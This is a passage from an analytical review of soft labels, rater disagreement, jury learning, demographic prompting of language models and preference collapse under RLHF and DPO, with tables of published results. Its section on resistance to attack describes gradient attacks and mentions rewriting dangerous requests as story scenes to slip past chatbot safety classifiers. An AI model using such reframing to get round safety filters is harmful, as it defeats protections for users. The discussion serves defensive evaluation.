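*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets. In ChaosNLI, 100 people labelled each of 3,113 pairs of statements for natural language inference, the same task as in VariErr. In POPQUORN, an average of 6.7 raters graded the politeness of each of 3,700 texts on a five-level scale. The third dataset is a selection of 1,103 images from CIFAR-10H, many of them disputed.

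To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers used existing models to turn each text or image into a list of numbers and trained only a small network on those numbers. They tuned the training settings separately for each type of label and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Dataset | Accuracy: majority labels | Accuracy: soft labels | KL divergence: majority labels | KL divergence: soft labels |
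|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H selection | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

The soft-label models more closely matched the share of raters who chose each label on all three datasets. They were more accurate only on ChaosNLI, and the differences on the other two were well within what chance could produce. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but their individual figures are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%.

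Some reduction was to be expected, since the score is the training loss of the soft-label models minus a constant. The majority-label models were aiming at something else. (The paper also defends this score with a mistaken argument. It claims that the reverse form of KL divergence, which swaps p and q, would be lowest for a model that puts all its probability on the top label. For shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, such a model scores 0.51, while a model that matches the shares scores 0. The choice of score is reasonable anyway.)

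Training on the full spread of labels made the model's uncertainty match disagreement among raters more closely. The correlation between the two rose from 0.130 to 0.284 on ChaosNLI and from 0.353 to 0.493 on the image selection. These are real improvements, but a correlation of 0.284 means that the model's uncertainty accounts for only about 8% of the variation in disagreement, so the claim that such models are "uncertain precisely where humans are" is much too strong.

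Gains like these may also come from corrected labels. Asking several people about an image corrects wrong labels as well as recording doubt, and the corrections would improve a model even if the developer discarded the record of doubt. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects using about 5,500 images of digits. Just over half came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The rest came from a synthetic version in which one AI model had blended pairs of digits and another had supplied the probability of each digit.

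The 480 raters answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9, and each image received between three and ten ratings, six on average. The raters' majority differed from the original label on about 3% of the handwritten images, and from the machine's most probable digit on about 33% of the synthetic ones. The researchers then trained three small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the human soft labels. Results for the best network, LeNet, were:

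| Test against the new human labels | Original labels | New majority labels | Human soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, unanimous: accuracy | 93.9% | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| Handwritten, disputed: accuracy | 73.9% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| Handwritten, disputed: KL divergence | 2.21 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Synthetic, unanimous: accuracy | 77.7% | 92.5% | 96.5% |
| Synthetic, disputed: accuracy | 56.3% | 60.7% | 65.1% |
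| Synthetic, disputed: KL divergence | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Replacing the original labels with the new majority labels shows the effect of correction. This effect was large for the synthetic images on which raters agreed, and close to zero for the handwritten ones, whose labels were already good. Replacing the majority labels with soft labels, which include the raters' doubt, raised accuracy by 1.6 to 4.4 points. Soft labels helped even on unanimous images, for which the two kinds of label are identical, so the benefit there must have come from the disputed images in the training data.

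The effect on KL divergence was far larger. On disputed images, soft labels cut it by 60% for handwritten digits and by nearly half for synthetic ones. On unanimous images it hardly changed. This is the clearest evidence that soft labels make the model less sure about disputed images, as their supporters expect, and that correcting labels does not have the same effect.

Soft labels are less certain to improve accuracy. A model that assigns "unsafe" a probability of 0.99 and one that assigns it 0.6 give the same answer, and accuracy depends only on the answer. Soft labels can raise accuracy indirectly, by keeping a model from learning too much from doubtful cases, but the gains are a few points at most, and Singh and colleagues found none on two of the three datasets they used.

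These results also depend on what counts as correct. An original MNIST label records the digit the writer meant, while the new label records what other people see. A bank reading handwritten cheques needs the digit the writer meant. When accuracy was measured against the original labels, soft labels improved LeNet's score on disputed handwritten digits by only one or two points, about as much as the results varied between runs.

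### Would any softening do?

Label smoothing also makes a classifier less confident, and it is much cheaper than collecting human soft labels because it requires no extra raters. It takes a fixed amount of probability away from the chosen label and spreads it evenly over all the labels. With two labels and 10% smoothing, the target for "unsafe" falls from 1 to 0.95 and the target for "safe" rises from 0 to 0.05. If label smoothing works as well as human soft labels, the benefit of soft labels has little to do with people's judgements.

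Label smoothing treats every item alike. Suppose that raters are unanimous on half of a chatbot's replies and split six to four on the other half. A developer could smooth the labels so that the majority label always has a target of 0.8. A model that fits these targets is perfectly calibrated, because on average 80% of raters agree with its answer. But its confidence is 20 percentage points too low on every unanimous reply and 20 points too high on every disputed one. A calibration score that pools all the replies would miss these errors, but KL divergence would detect them.

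Collins and colleagues found a similar pattern. They trained networks on 7,000 images, 6,100 of which kept their official labels. For the remaining 900, they compared several kinds of label, including "uniform" labels, which make every category equally likely and so give no information about what the picture shows. They tested the networks on 3,000 other images against the CIFAR-10H labels.

| Labels for the 900 images | Loss | Calibration error |
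|---|---|---|
| Official | 2.03 | 0.277 |
| Uniform | 1.60 | 0.203 |
| 51 raters | 1.33 | 0.201 |
| 6 raters | 1.37 | 0.203 |

Uniform labels improved calibration as much as human labels did. Human labels were better only on the loss, which also depends on whether the network assigns the remaining probability to plausible alternatives to its top answer. A developer who needs only better average calibration may not need human soft labels.

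The comparison is slightly biased against the human labels, because the uniform labels also drew on information from raters. People had disagreed on most of the 900 images, so the uniform labels trained the network to be unsure about images that people found hard. Ordinary label smoothing would not have used that information.

Peterson and colleagues compared human labels for individual images with stronger alternatives, using networks already trained on 50,000 other photographs. One alternative was mixup, which blends two training images and their labels. Another gave every image in a category the average human label for that category, so every cat was labelled as equally dog-like. A third replaced human labels with the predictions of eight trained networks. Human labels for individual images gave the best match to people's judgements of new images. Their advantage was less consistent when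 the networks were tested against the official labels of newly collected photographs. For VGG, the loss (lower is better) was 0.49 with individual human labels, 0.51 with category averages and 0.56 with mixup. For PyramidNet, category averages did better (0.32) than individual labels (0.35). The comparison did not include plain label smoothing.

Neither of the 2026 papers compares human labels with label smoothing either. Pavlovic and colleagues do show that one kind of machine-made soft label is a poor substitute for human labels. For one of their networks trained on the synthetic digits, the correlation between the model's confidence and the share of raters who felt unsure was −0.72 with human soft labels, −0.38 with majority labels and only −0.10 with the machine's probabilities. Yet the networks trained on the machine's labels appeared to do very well when tested against more labels from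 the same source. On disputed images, LeNet scored 88% against the machine's labels but 56% against the raters' majority labels. These results are evidence against only the method that produced these labels, and better methods might come closer to human judgement.

Human labels seem to add information about which items are doubtful and what the plausible alternatives are, which uniform softening cannot provide. It is much less clear how much this adds over well-tuned label smoothing, but a developer could find out with little extra work by including label smoothing in the comparison.

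### Resistance to attack

A safety classifier has to withstand attempts to fool it. Peterson and colleagues tested this kind of robustness with two attacks that alter an image too slightly to matter to a person. The first, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by one small step in the direction that most increases the network's loss. The second, projected gradient descent, repeats such steps.

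After the first attack, accuracy averaged over the eight networks was about 21% with official labels and about 25% with human ones. Five networks did better with human labels, two did slightly worse and one did the same. After the second attack, accuracy was 0% with official labels and 1% with human ones.

The researchers nevertheless concluded that human labels confer robustness, because the loss after an attack was much lower with them. For the network DenseNet, the loss after the first attack was 6.9 with official labels and 3.0 with human labels, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.1% and 5% for the right category. With probabilities that low, the network would normally choose a wrong category, and its accuracy was 17% with official labels and 19% with human labels. The network trained on human labels assigned lower probabilities to its wrong answers, which could help a system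 that sends uncertain cases to a person but not one that acts on the most likely label.

Collins and colleagues measured robustness by the loss after the first attack, so their results have the same limitation. They also tried projected gradient descent, but found the measure unstable. Singh and colleagues list "improved robustness" among their findings, but they mean that the soft-label models could train for longer before overfitting. They did not attack their models or test them on data from a different source.

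Even a strong result on images would be a poor guide to chatbots. People who want to get a dangerous request past a safety classifier rewrite it, for instance as a scene in a story. A soft label records how people judged the original wording and contains no information about the rewritten versions. Human labels for photographs show which of ten categories resemble each other, but with only "safe" and "unsafe" to choose from, there is no such structure to learn.

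### A soft label from three raters

Singh and colleagues argue that raters' shares are the correct target and "not a noisy estimate of it". That can be true only of the shares in the whole population of interest. The shares in a small sample are certainly noisy. If 60% of people would call a response unsafe, three raters produce these soft labels:

| Raters who say "unsafe" | Soft label | How often this happens |
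|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 6% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 29% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 43% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 22% |

All three raters agree more than a quarter of the time, and the soft label is then the same as a hard one. The soft label's typical error is 28 percentage points with three raters, 20 with six, 15 with ten and 7 with fifty.

This is less serious for training than it looks, because the errors go in both directions. Over many similar responses, the soft labels average 0.6, so a model that learns what those responses have in common can still arrive at the right figure. Majority labels from the same raters would exaggerate the majority, as in the earlier example of the jokes. But a model that memorises individual training examples will also memorise the noise. This may be one reason why soft labels changed so little in Muhumuza and colleagues' experiment on hateful posts, where each post had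 only three raters.

Noise is a bigger problem when the soft labels are also used to test the model. A perfect model that always predicts 0.6 for such responses would still have an average KL divergence of 0.21 from labels based on three raters. Some of the remaining divergence on POPQUORN, which has fewer than seven raters per text and five possible grades, probably comes from this noise.

Pavlovic and colleagues conclude from their work on handwritten digits that six good ratings are enough for large gains in calibration. Six may not be enough for judgements of safety. One person looking at a badly written digit can report that it might be a 4 or a 9, so each rating captures much of the uncertainty the developer wants to measure. People who disagree about whether a joke is insulting may each be quite certain. If asked for probabilities, they would give answers near 0 or 1, and the developer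 would have to ask more people to learn how many hold each view.

### From calibration to safety

Soft labels are useful when a developer wants a chatbot's safety filter to act on a minority's objections. Suppose that none of ten raters objects to one reply and four of ten object to another. The majority label is "safe" for both, so training on it doesn't teach a classifier to separate them. Soft labels give the classifier targets of 0 and 0.4, and a company that wants to block anything more than a fifth of people consider unsafe can then set its threshold at 0.2. If the filter instead blocks a reply whenever "unsafe" is more likely than "safe", soft labels will often change nothing, because the majority view still determines the result.

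That would improve safety if the minority is right, or if its objection is reason enough to block the reply. In DICES, the majority called 30% of the conversations safe when the expert had called them unsafe. Some raters presumably sided with the expert on many of these, and a classifier trained on soft labels could flag them at a low threshold. But it would also flag replies that a few people disliked for poor reasons, and blocking too many replies makes a chatbot less useful.

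KL divergence does not measure this trade-off. To test it directly, a developer could train two classifiers on the same conversations, one on majority labels and one on soft labels, and set their thresholds so that both block the same share of harmless replies. The developer could then count how many harmful replies each one lets through. A fair test would also include a third classifier trained with label smoothing, and would use replies that were not judged harmful by the same raters who supplied the training labels.

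## Predicting individual raters and deciding whose judgement counts

A soft label can show that 40% of people object to a reply, but not whether those people include nearly everyone in one small community. Nobody has rated a new reply yet, so a model has to predict how particular people would rate it. The company that runs the chatbot then has to decide how much weight to give each prediction.

### One output for each rater

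Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, compared three designs for predicting individual raters. All of them use BERT to turn a text into a list of numbers. An ordinary classifier adds one output to BERT and learns the majority label. The alternatives were:

- an ensemble, which trains a separate copy of BERT for each rater on the texts that person labelled
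- a multi-label model, which has one copy of BERT and a single final layer that predicts every rater's label
- a multi-task model, which has one copy of BERT and a separate final layer for each rater

In the last two designs, every text helps train the shared part, while each rater's output is trained only on that rater's labels. Most raters see only some of the texts, so the loss for each text adds up the errors only for the raters who labelled it. After training, the model predicts every rater's label for any new text. The developer can take a vote among these predictions or look at them one by one.

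The main test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. About three of 18 raters judged whether each post was hate speech. The table compares each model's predictions with the raters' majority labels. Precision is the share of flagged posts that the majority labelled hateful, and recall is the share of those hateful posts that the model flagged.

| Design | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
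|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| Ensemble | 64.0% | 46.1% | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Multi-label | 66.0% | 50.2% | 56.9 | 22.8 minutes |
| Multi-task | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

The multi-task model had the best F1 and took less than two minutes longer to train than the ordinary classifier. It scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms, but it missed more hate speech. The two models classified 1,945 posts differently, including about 434 hateful posts that only the ordinary classifier caught and about 147 that only the multi-task model caught. One post said it was OK to be a Nazi. All its raters had labelled it hateful, but only 44% of the multi-task model's outputs matched that label, so the model classified the post as not hateful.

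The higher F1 is therefore not clearly an improvement for a safety filter. As with soft labels, a fair test would compare the models at the same rate of false alarms. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest flagging posts on which the outputs disagree strongly, because a verdict of "not hateful" was often wrong for those posts.

The split among the outputs also predicted how much the raters disagreed better than the ordinary classifier's confidence did. However, a single-output model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well as the multi-task model. A developer who only wants to send divisive posts to a person therefore doesn't need to predict individual raters' judgements.

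Results were weaker on Reddit comments that 82 raters had labelled for six emotions. The multi-task model did better than the ordinary classifier on two emotions and worse on four. Some raters had labelled few comments, and the emotions were rare (on average, raters marked only 1.6% of comments as fearful), so some outputs had no positive training examples. When the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels, the multi-task model did better on four emotions, though the two models' scores still largely overlapped across runs. Excluding the other 29 raters is also a problem if the aim is to represent everyone.

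*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes a compromise that clusters raters who tend to agree and trains the model on one set of labels per cluster. It reports better results than with either majority labels or individual raters, and less computation than training a separate model for each person, though the training times above show that a shared network already avoids most of that extra computation. Pooling raters gives each output more training examples, but a rater who agrees with nobody still has to go into some cluster, where other people's labels will outweigh theirs.

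### Telling the model who the rater is

Giving a model a separate output for each rater is impractical when thousands of raters have each labelled a few items. The developer can instead give the model the rater's identity or profile along with the text, so that it gives different answers for different raters.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) predicted how individual raters would score the toxicity of social media comments. Their data covered 107,620 comments and 17,280 raters. Five people had scored each comment from 0 to 4, and most people had scored about 20 comments. The method works like a film recommendation service, which predicts what someone will enjoy from that person's own ratings and those of similar people. The researchers' network combines three lists of numbers, for the comment, the rater's demographic groups and the individual rater. It learns the group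 numbers from everyone in the group, which helps when a rater has few labels. The individual numbers capture how that rater differs from the group.

The predictions were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that predicted the same score for every rater. Part of this gain may come from learning how strict each rater is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each rater alone made a standard classifier far more accurate.

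A large language model can imitate a rater without further training if the prompt includes some of that person's past labels. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and two other models ten items that one rater had labelled, then asked how the same person would label a new one. They repeated this for each of the new item's raters and combined the answers into a soft label. They chose the ten examples either for their similarity to the new item or to reflect how often the rater used each label, and the choice made little difference.

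The models learned some of the raters' individual habits. In one task, raters scored from −5 to 5 how closely two questions matched in meaning, and one rater gave 0 to many pairs that others would have scored below zero. The models reproduced this habit when predicting that rater's scores, and they never predicted 0 for two other raters who rarely used it.

But the models often predicted that everyone would agree when the real raters were split. In one exchange, someone reminisces about the coins people once used in India, and another person replies, "How old are you?" Most raters considered the reply ironic, though it looks like a plain question. This is a serious weakness, because individual predictions help a developer most when the disagreement isn't obvious from the text.

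### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

LeWiDi, short for Learning With Disagreements, is a series of competitions in which teams test such methods on the same data. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report the third edition, which attracted 15 teams. It had two tasks: predicting the soft label of each item, and predicting the label that each particular rater had chosen. The results for individual raters were:

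| What raters judged | Items | Raters | Error of the best system | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony, yes or no, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Whether two questions match, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 500 | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The baseline always predicts the most frequent label. For irony and the last task, which used the VariErr data, the error is the share of wrong predictions. For the two graded tasks, it is the average distance between the prediction and the rater's answer, as a share of the scale.

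The overall winner, Opt-ICL, used a language model that its team had trained further on more than 40 datasets in which people disagree, and then on each competition dataset. Its prompt included as many of the rater's past labels as would fit. When the team tested the parts of the system separately, past labels produced large gains and demographic details added almost nothing. This makes sense because a group's average is a poor guide to the habits of any one member, which past labels show.

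Profiles may still be useful despite the winner's experience. The sarcasm data included only gender and age, and some of that was missing. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity improved its smaller model, RoBERTa.

The top three teams also computed their soft labels from predictions about individual raters, which suggests that modelling individuals can help even if a developer only wants the overall shares. It isn't essential, though, because a system with no information about raters tied with Opt-ICL for first place in the soft-label task for irony.

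Individual raters' labels were hardest to predict for irony. Opt-ICL was the only system to beat the baseline significantly, and it got 28.9% of the labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of raters was the cause. But the sarcasm data had more raters and fewer labels from each, and four systems beat the baseline there. The irony data's nine languages may better explain the difficulty. The two other models that Ignatev and colleagues tried got between 37% and 40% of the irony labels wrong, which the team attributes to the models' weak support for several of the languages. The irony labels were also yes-or-no answers, which reveal less about a person's habits than the sarcasm data's scores from 1 to 6.

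The largest gains came from the two datasets in which the same four people had labelled every item and explained each choice in writing. Ordinary labelling projects rarely collect such data, and these two test sets had only 50 items each.

Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test how well models predict the judgements of new raters. A deployed chatbot has millions of users who have never labelled anything. The best results in the competition depended on raters' past labels, but for these users the developer has, at most, demographic details.

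### The people whom models predict badly

Individual predictions are supposed to help the people whom a majority vote overrules. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 15 prediction methods on 46 English datasets. The methods included simple averages and networks with one output per rater, but no prompted language models. The researchers held back 5% of the labels in each dataset and measured how well each method predicted them for each rater. They then related the error to how often other raters disagreed with that rater and how much of the dataset the rater had left unlabelled.

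Raters who disagreed more with others were harder to predict. With ratings scaled from 0 to 1, the squared error rose by 0.025 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033) for each standard deviation of extra disagreement. If the squared error for a typical rater were 0.10, a miss of about 32% of the scale, it would be 0.125, or about 35% of the scale, for a rater whose disagreement was one standard deviation above average. The effect is modest, but it did not depend on any one family of methods, including the simple averages.

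So the models work worst for the people most likely to be outvoted. Majority labels might serve these people even worse, so this weakness doesn't justify going back to them. But developers should check accuracy separately for raters with unusual opinions, because a good average can hide poor predictions for them.

The reason for the pattern is less clear. Some of the contrary raters probably have firm minority views that the models failed to learn. Others may have been careless, and no model can predict random answers. Lowmanstone and colleagues advise developers who want high model performance to focus on guidelines that increase agreement. This would probably improve the scores, but where the disagreement was sincere, it would do so by removing the views the models were supposed to learn.

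The number of labels a person had supplied made no significant difference to how well the model predicted that person's labels. This is surprising because Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had trouble with raters who contributed little, though that trouble came partly from emotions so rare that some outputs had no training examples. The newer result is also only a correlation, since the researchers didn't remove anyone's labels to see whether predictions for that person got worse.

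### Three verdicts from the same ratings

Even perfect predictions would not settle what a safety filter should do. Suppose 100 raters judge a chatbot's joke about a community, and 20 of them belong to that community. Fourteen of those 20 (70%) call the joke unsafe, as do 16 of the other 80 (20%).

| Rule | Share saying "unsafe" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all raters | (14 + 16) / 100 = 30% | allow |
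| Block if most members of any group object | 14 / 20 = 70% | block |
| Jury of 12 with eight seats for the community | (8 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.2) / 12 = 53% | block |

The rules give different results from the same ratings, so collecting more ratings or training a better model would not settle which rule to use. Someone has to choose, and a developer who trains on majority labels has also chosen a rule, perhaps without realizing it.

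The third rule comes from Gordon and colleagues, who call their approach jury learning. It works in four steps:

1. The developer decides how many seats each kind of rater gets.
2. The software fills the seats with raters drawn at random from the dataset.
3. The model predicts each juror's verdict on the new item, and the software combines the verdicts.
4. The software repeats this with many other juries of the same composition and takes the result of the median jury.

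The jurors are real people, but the model predicts their verdicts. Taking the median limits the effect of bad predictions about a few jurors, but it doesn't help much if the model is wrong about most of them in the same way.

The repetition also shows how close a case is. If the software draws the jurors from these 100 raters, about 46% of juries will have at least seven votes for "unsafe", 30% will tie at six to six, and 24% will have a majority for "safe". The average share of "unsafe" votes across juries is 53%, so a developer who uses the average would block the joke. But the method's own rule uses the median jury, which is tied, so the verdict depends on how the developer treats ties.

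The verdict also depends on a single seat. If the community had seven seats instead of eight, the average would fall to 49% and the joke would be allowed. Gordon and colleagues built a tool that finds the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its decision. Anyone who uses such juries should run it routinely and look more closely at verdicts that depend on one seat out of 12.

### Who may set the seats

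Gordon and colleagues want the developer to make this choice explicitly. They argue that every classifier already gives some people more influence than others, and that under a majority vote this influence depends on who happened to label the data. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White raters and 31.5 times its share of non-binary raters, and changed 14% of the classifications. We can't tell from that figure how many of the changed classifications were better.

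The DIVE data on harmful images allow a similar comparison using people's actual ratings. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew one panel of five raters from a single group and another of five from everyone else, and looked for images that one panel would probably flag and the other would pass. Of the 450 images in the bias category, an all-Black, all-Latino or all-South Asian panel flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panel passed. Even panels this extreme agree on most images, so the choice of raters affects only a minority of cases, though these may be the cases people care about most.

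Moderators and developers may not be the right people to decide whose judgement counts. Gordon and colleagues imagine the owner of a news-sharing site inviting its members to help design the jury. They agree to reserve four seats for whichever group an article concerns, such as women for articles on women's rights. That seems sensible, since people who are often insulted are good at recognising insults and suffer most if the filter misses one. But somebody must then decide which group an item concerns, and a joke about abuse by priests could concern either Catholics or survivors.

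Whoever controls the seats can pick them to get a desired result, and the tool that finds the smallest change to the seats that would flip a verdict would make this easier. Gordon and colleagues claim progress only "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". A company could reduce the risk by choosing the seats before it sees any verdicts, publishing them, and letting the people affected challenge them.

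Comparing these verdicts to a jury's makes them seem more legitimate than they are. Real jurors hear evidence and can change each other's minds. A simulated juror's vote is the predicted opinion of someone who may once have been paid to score 20 comments and who will never see the case.

Blocking the joke in the example to protect one group also overrules the 70 people who found it safe, including six members of the community. Suppose that each of them loses one unit of value if the filter blocks the joke, and each of the 30 objectors loses c units if it doesn't. Blocking is then better only if c is greater than 70/30, or about 2.3. The jury of 12 uses a different weighting. It has eight seats for the 20 members of the community and four for the other 80 people, so each member has eight times as much influence as anyone else. This may be justified if such jokes hurt members far more than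 others, but the company should state and defend that reason.

A rule that lets any group block an item can also block harmless ones by accident. Suppose that 30% of people in every group dislike a reply, so no group has a special complaint. If the developer asks five people from each of 12 groups, there is an 88% chance that most of the raters in at least one group will object by luck alone. With 20 people per group, the chance is still 19%. The rule therefore needs large groups or a margin for error. (Max-min preference tuning applies the same principle of protecting the worst-served group when training a chatbot.)

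Mistaken blocks also affect some people more than others. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues note that toxicity classifiers have tended to overestimate the toxicity of African American English. A filter that blocks more in order to protect Black users could therefore remove more of what they write. For close cases, it may be better to show a warning or ask a person to decide.

### AI models as simulated raters

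Recruiting hundreds of varied raters is expensive, so developers may want to simulate them with a language model. In demographic prompting, developers describe a person's age, gender or ethnicity to the model and ask how that person would rate an item. If this worked, it would be especially useful for predicting the ratings of people who have supplied no past labels.

Rastogi and colleagues prompted a small version of Google's Gemma model to rate DIVE's images as a member of each demographic group. They compared its scores with the human ratings using Kendall's tau, a measure of how often two sets of scores put a pair of items in the same order. It is 1 if they always do and 0 if there is no relationship. The average tau was about 0.23 with demographic information and 0.02 without. Ignoring ties, the model put about 62% of pairs in the same order as the human raters with demographic information,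 and 51% without. Adding example ratings to the prompt made no clear difference.

The correlation rose from almost nothing to between 0.21 and 0.25 for every broad group. Without demographic information, the model could hardly tell more harmful images from less harmful ones, so mentioning a person may simply have helped it to use the rating scale. Evidence that the model captures differences between groups would require checking whether its answers as a young Black woman match young Black women's ratings better than older White men's. Rastogi and colleagues describe the model's ability to simulate people as low. However, no model could reach a correlation close to 1 here, because most combinations of age, gender and ethnicity had only about one human rating per image.

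Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) report in *Demographic Prompting at Scale* that models typically agreed best with human raters when the prompt included one to three of a rater's characteristics, and that agreement fell when it included all of them. They tested every combination of the available characteristics on five tasks, with five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. On toxicity, for example, Mistral reached a kappa of 0.323 when the prompt included a rater's politics and whether they were LGBTQ, compared with 0.276 when it included no characteristics.

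Even this finding slightly overstates the benefit of demographic prompting. In 12 of the 25 model-task pairs, no combination of characteristics beat a prompt without demographic information. Where one did, the comparison favoured it because it was the best of many. The toxicity data record eight characteristics, which give 255 combinations, and the best of 255 noisy scores will often beat a single score by luck. The full profile also had only a single score, so luck may explain part of its lower result too.

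However, chance can't explain all of the failures. When the prompt for judging politeness mentioned the rater's race, kappa fell from 0.349 to 0.252 for one model and from 0.244 to 0.101 for another.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues partly explain this. Prompting with characteristics was more likely to help when the groups they distinguish, such as men and women, responded to the same words in similar ways, and tended to fail when the groups responded in opposite ways. This suggests the method works best where groups differ least, or differ only in how strict they are, which is where developers need it less. The newest and largest models may do better, but only a comparison with real raters could show that.

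Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, made no such comparison. For their benchmark, Demo-SafetyBench, they had GPT-4o and two smaller models score the risk of prompts for people with various profiles. The prompts came from DICES and from additional machine-written text. The benchmark has 43,050 entries, which is puzzling because DICES-350 has exactly that many rows but only 350 different conversations.

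They conclude that safety evaluation of this kind can be "both scalable and demographically robust", because GPT-4o had a reliability of 0.87 and a demographic sensitivity of only 0.119. But reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that lies between topics, such as violence and privacy, rather than within them. A model that gave every prompt about violence the same high score and every prompt about privacy the same low one would get a perfect 1, regardless of how people rated the prompts. Demographic sensitivity measures how far the average scores for different groups are from the overall average. A model that ignored the profiles would get the ideal score of 0, although it would be useless as a substitute for varied raters.

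The simulated raters could have been checked against the real raters in DICES. They seem to have got the direction of the age difference wrong. All three models assigned less risk when given the profile of someone aged 18 to 25 than when given the profile of someone over 40. Homan and colleagues found the opposite among the real raters. The comparison isn't exact, because the models were scoring prompts and the people were judging a chatbot's replies. But a developer who replaced the human raters with these models could have concluded that young people were the easiest to satisfy.

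## Tuning language models on feedback from different groups

Preference tuning shapes what a chatbot writes by pushing its language model towards replies that a reward model scores highly. The standard method can turn a modest majority among raters into near-uniform behaviour in the model, even when the developer has recruited varied raters and kept all their judgements.

### How 60% becomes 98%

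Suppose that 60% of raters prefer reply A to a request and 40% prefer reply B. The formula that links scores to choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model, then gives the two replies these scores:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Nothing has gone wrong yet, since anyone can recover the 60–40 split from the gap of 0.41.

The trouble comes in the next step. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is the KL divergence between the tuned model and the starting model multiplied by a weight β. If the starting model was equally likely to give A or B, the best probability p of giving A satisfies

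β × ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.41

With β = 0.1, the logarithm has to be about 4.1. This means odds of 58 to 1, so the tuned model gives A about 98% of the time.

| Raters who prefer A | Tuned model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

A weight of 1 would match the raters here, but it would make tuning too weak elsewhere. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a helpful reply that the starting model gives only 5% of the time. With a weight of 1, the tuned model would give that reply only half the time.

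The tuned model's answers also depend on how often the starting model gave each one. With the 60% majority for A and a weight of 0.1, if the starting model gave B nine times out of ten, the tuned model would give A 87% of the time. If the starting model gave B 99 times out of 100, the tuned model would still mostly give B, even though the majority preferred A.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". Without any penalty, if just 51% of people prefer answer A, the best model gives A every time. They stress that the distortion remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They also cite earlier research in which language models often gave the dominant opinion over 99% probability.

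Better labels therefore can't solve the problem alone. The tuned model gives A 98.3% of the time if the developer keeps every rater's choice, and 99.8% of the time if three raters vote on each comparison and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, so tuning removes nearly all the difference between the two kinds of data.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that uses no separate reward model, has the same problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the score that DPO implicitly assigns to a reply as β × ln(tuned probability / starting probability). Setting the gap between two such scores to 0.41 again gives 98%. The formula also shows why tuning works poorly for replies that the starting model rarely gives. Their scores are unreliable, and a reply with a starting probability of zero has no score.

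These figures assume perfect training, run to its end point. Developers usually stop earlier, and a real chatbot chooses among countless replies, so the 98% figure is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

### Is matching the raters better?

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety, equal to the negative logarithm of a reply's probability. In the example, the best p then satisfies ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.41, and the tuned model gives A 60% of the time, regardless of how often the starting model gave it. The version they tested is limited to replies that resemble natural language. Otherwise the bonus could reward the many possible replies that are gibberish.

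They tested it on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and measured the KL divergence between each tuned model and the preferences implied by its reward model. For Llama, the divergence was 2.23 with standard tuning and 1.57 with the new method. For OPT, it was 1.16 with standard tuning and 0.68 with the new method. The new method therefore brought both models closer to those preferences, as intended, but didn't match them fully. Because the comparison was with a reward model, it doesn't show that people found the replies more representative.

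It isn't obvious that they would. If the chatbot gives A to everyone, 60% of users get the reply they prefer. If it gives A to a random 60% of users and B to the rest, the share who get what they prefer is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

Choosing replies in the same proportions as the raters satisfies fewer people than always choosing the majority's reply. It is fairer, because users who prefer B get it 40% of the time instead of almost never, but it randomly gives many people in both groups the reply they don't want. It would be better to find out which reply each user wants.

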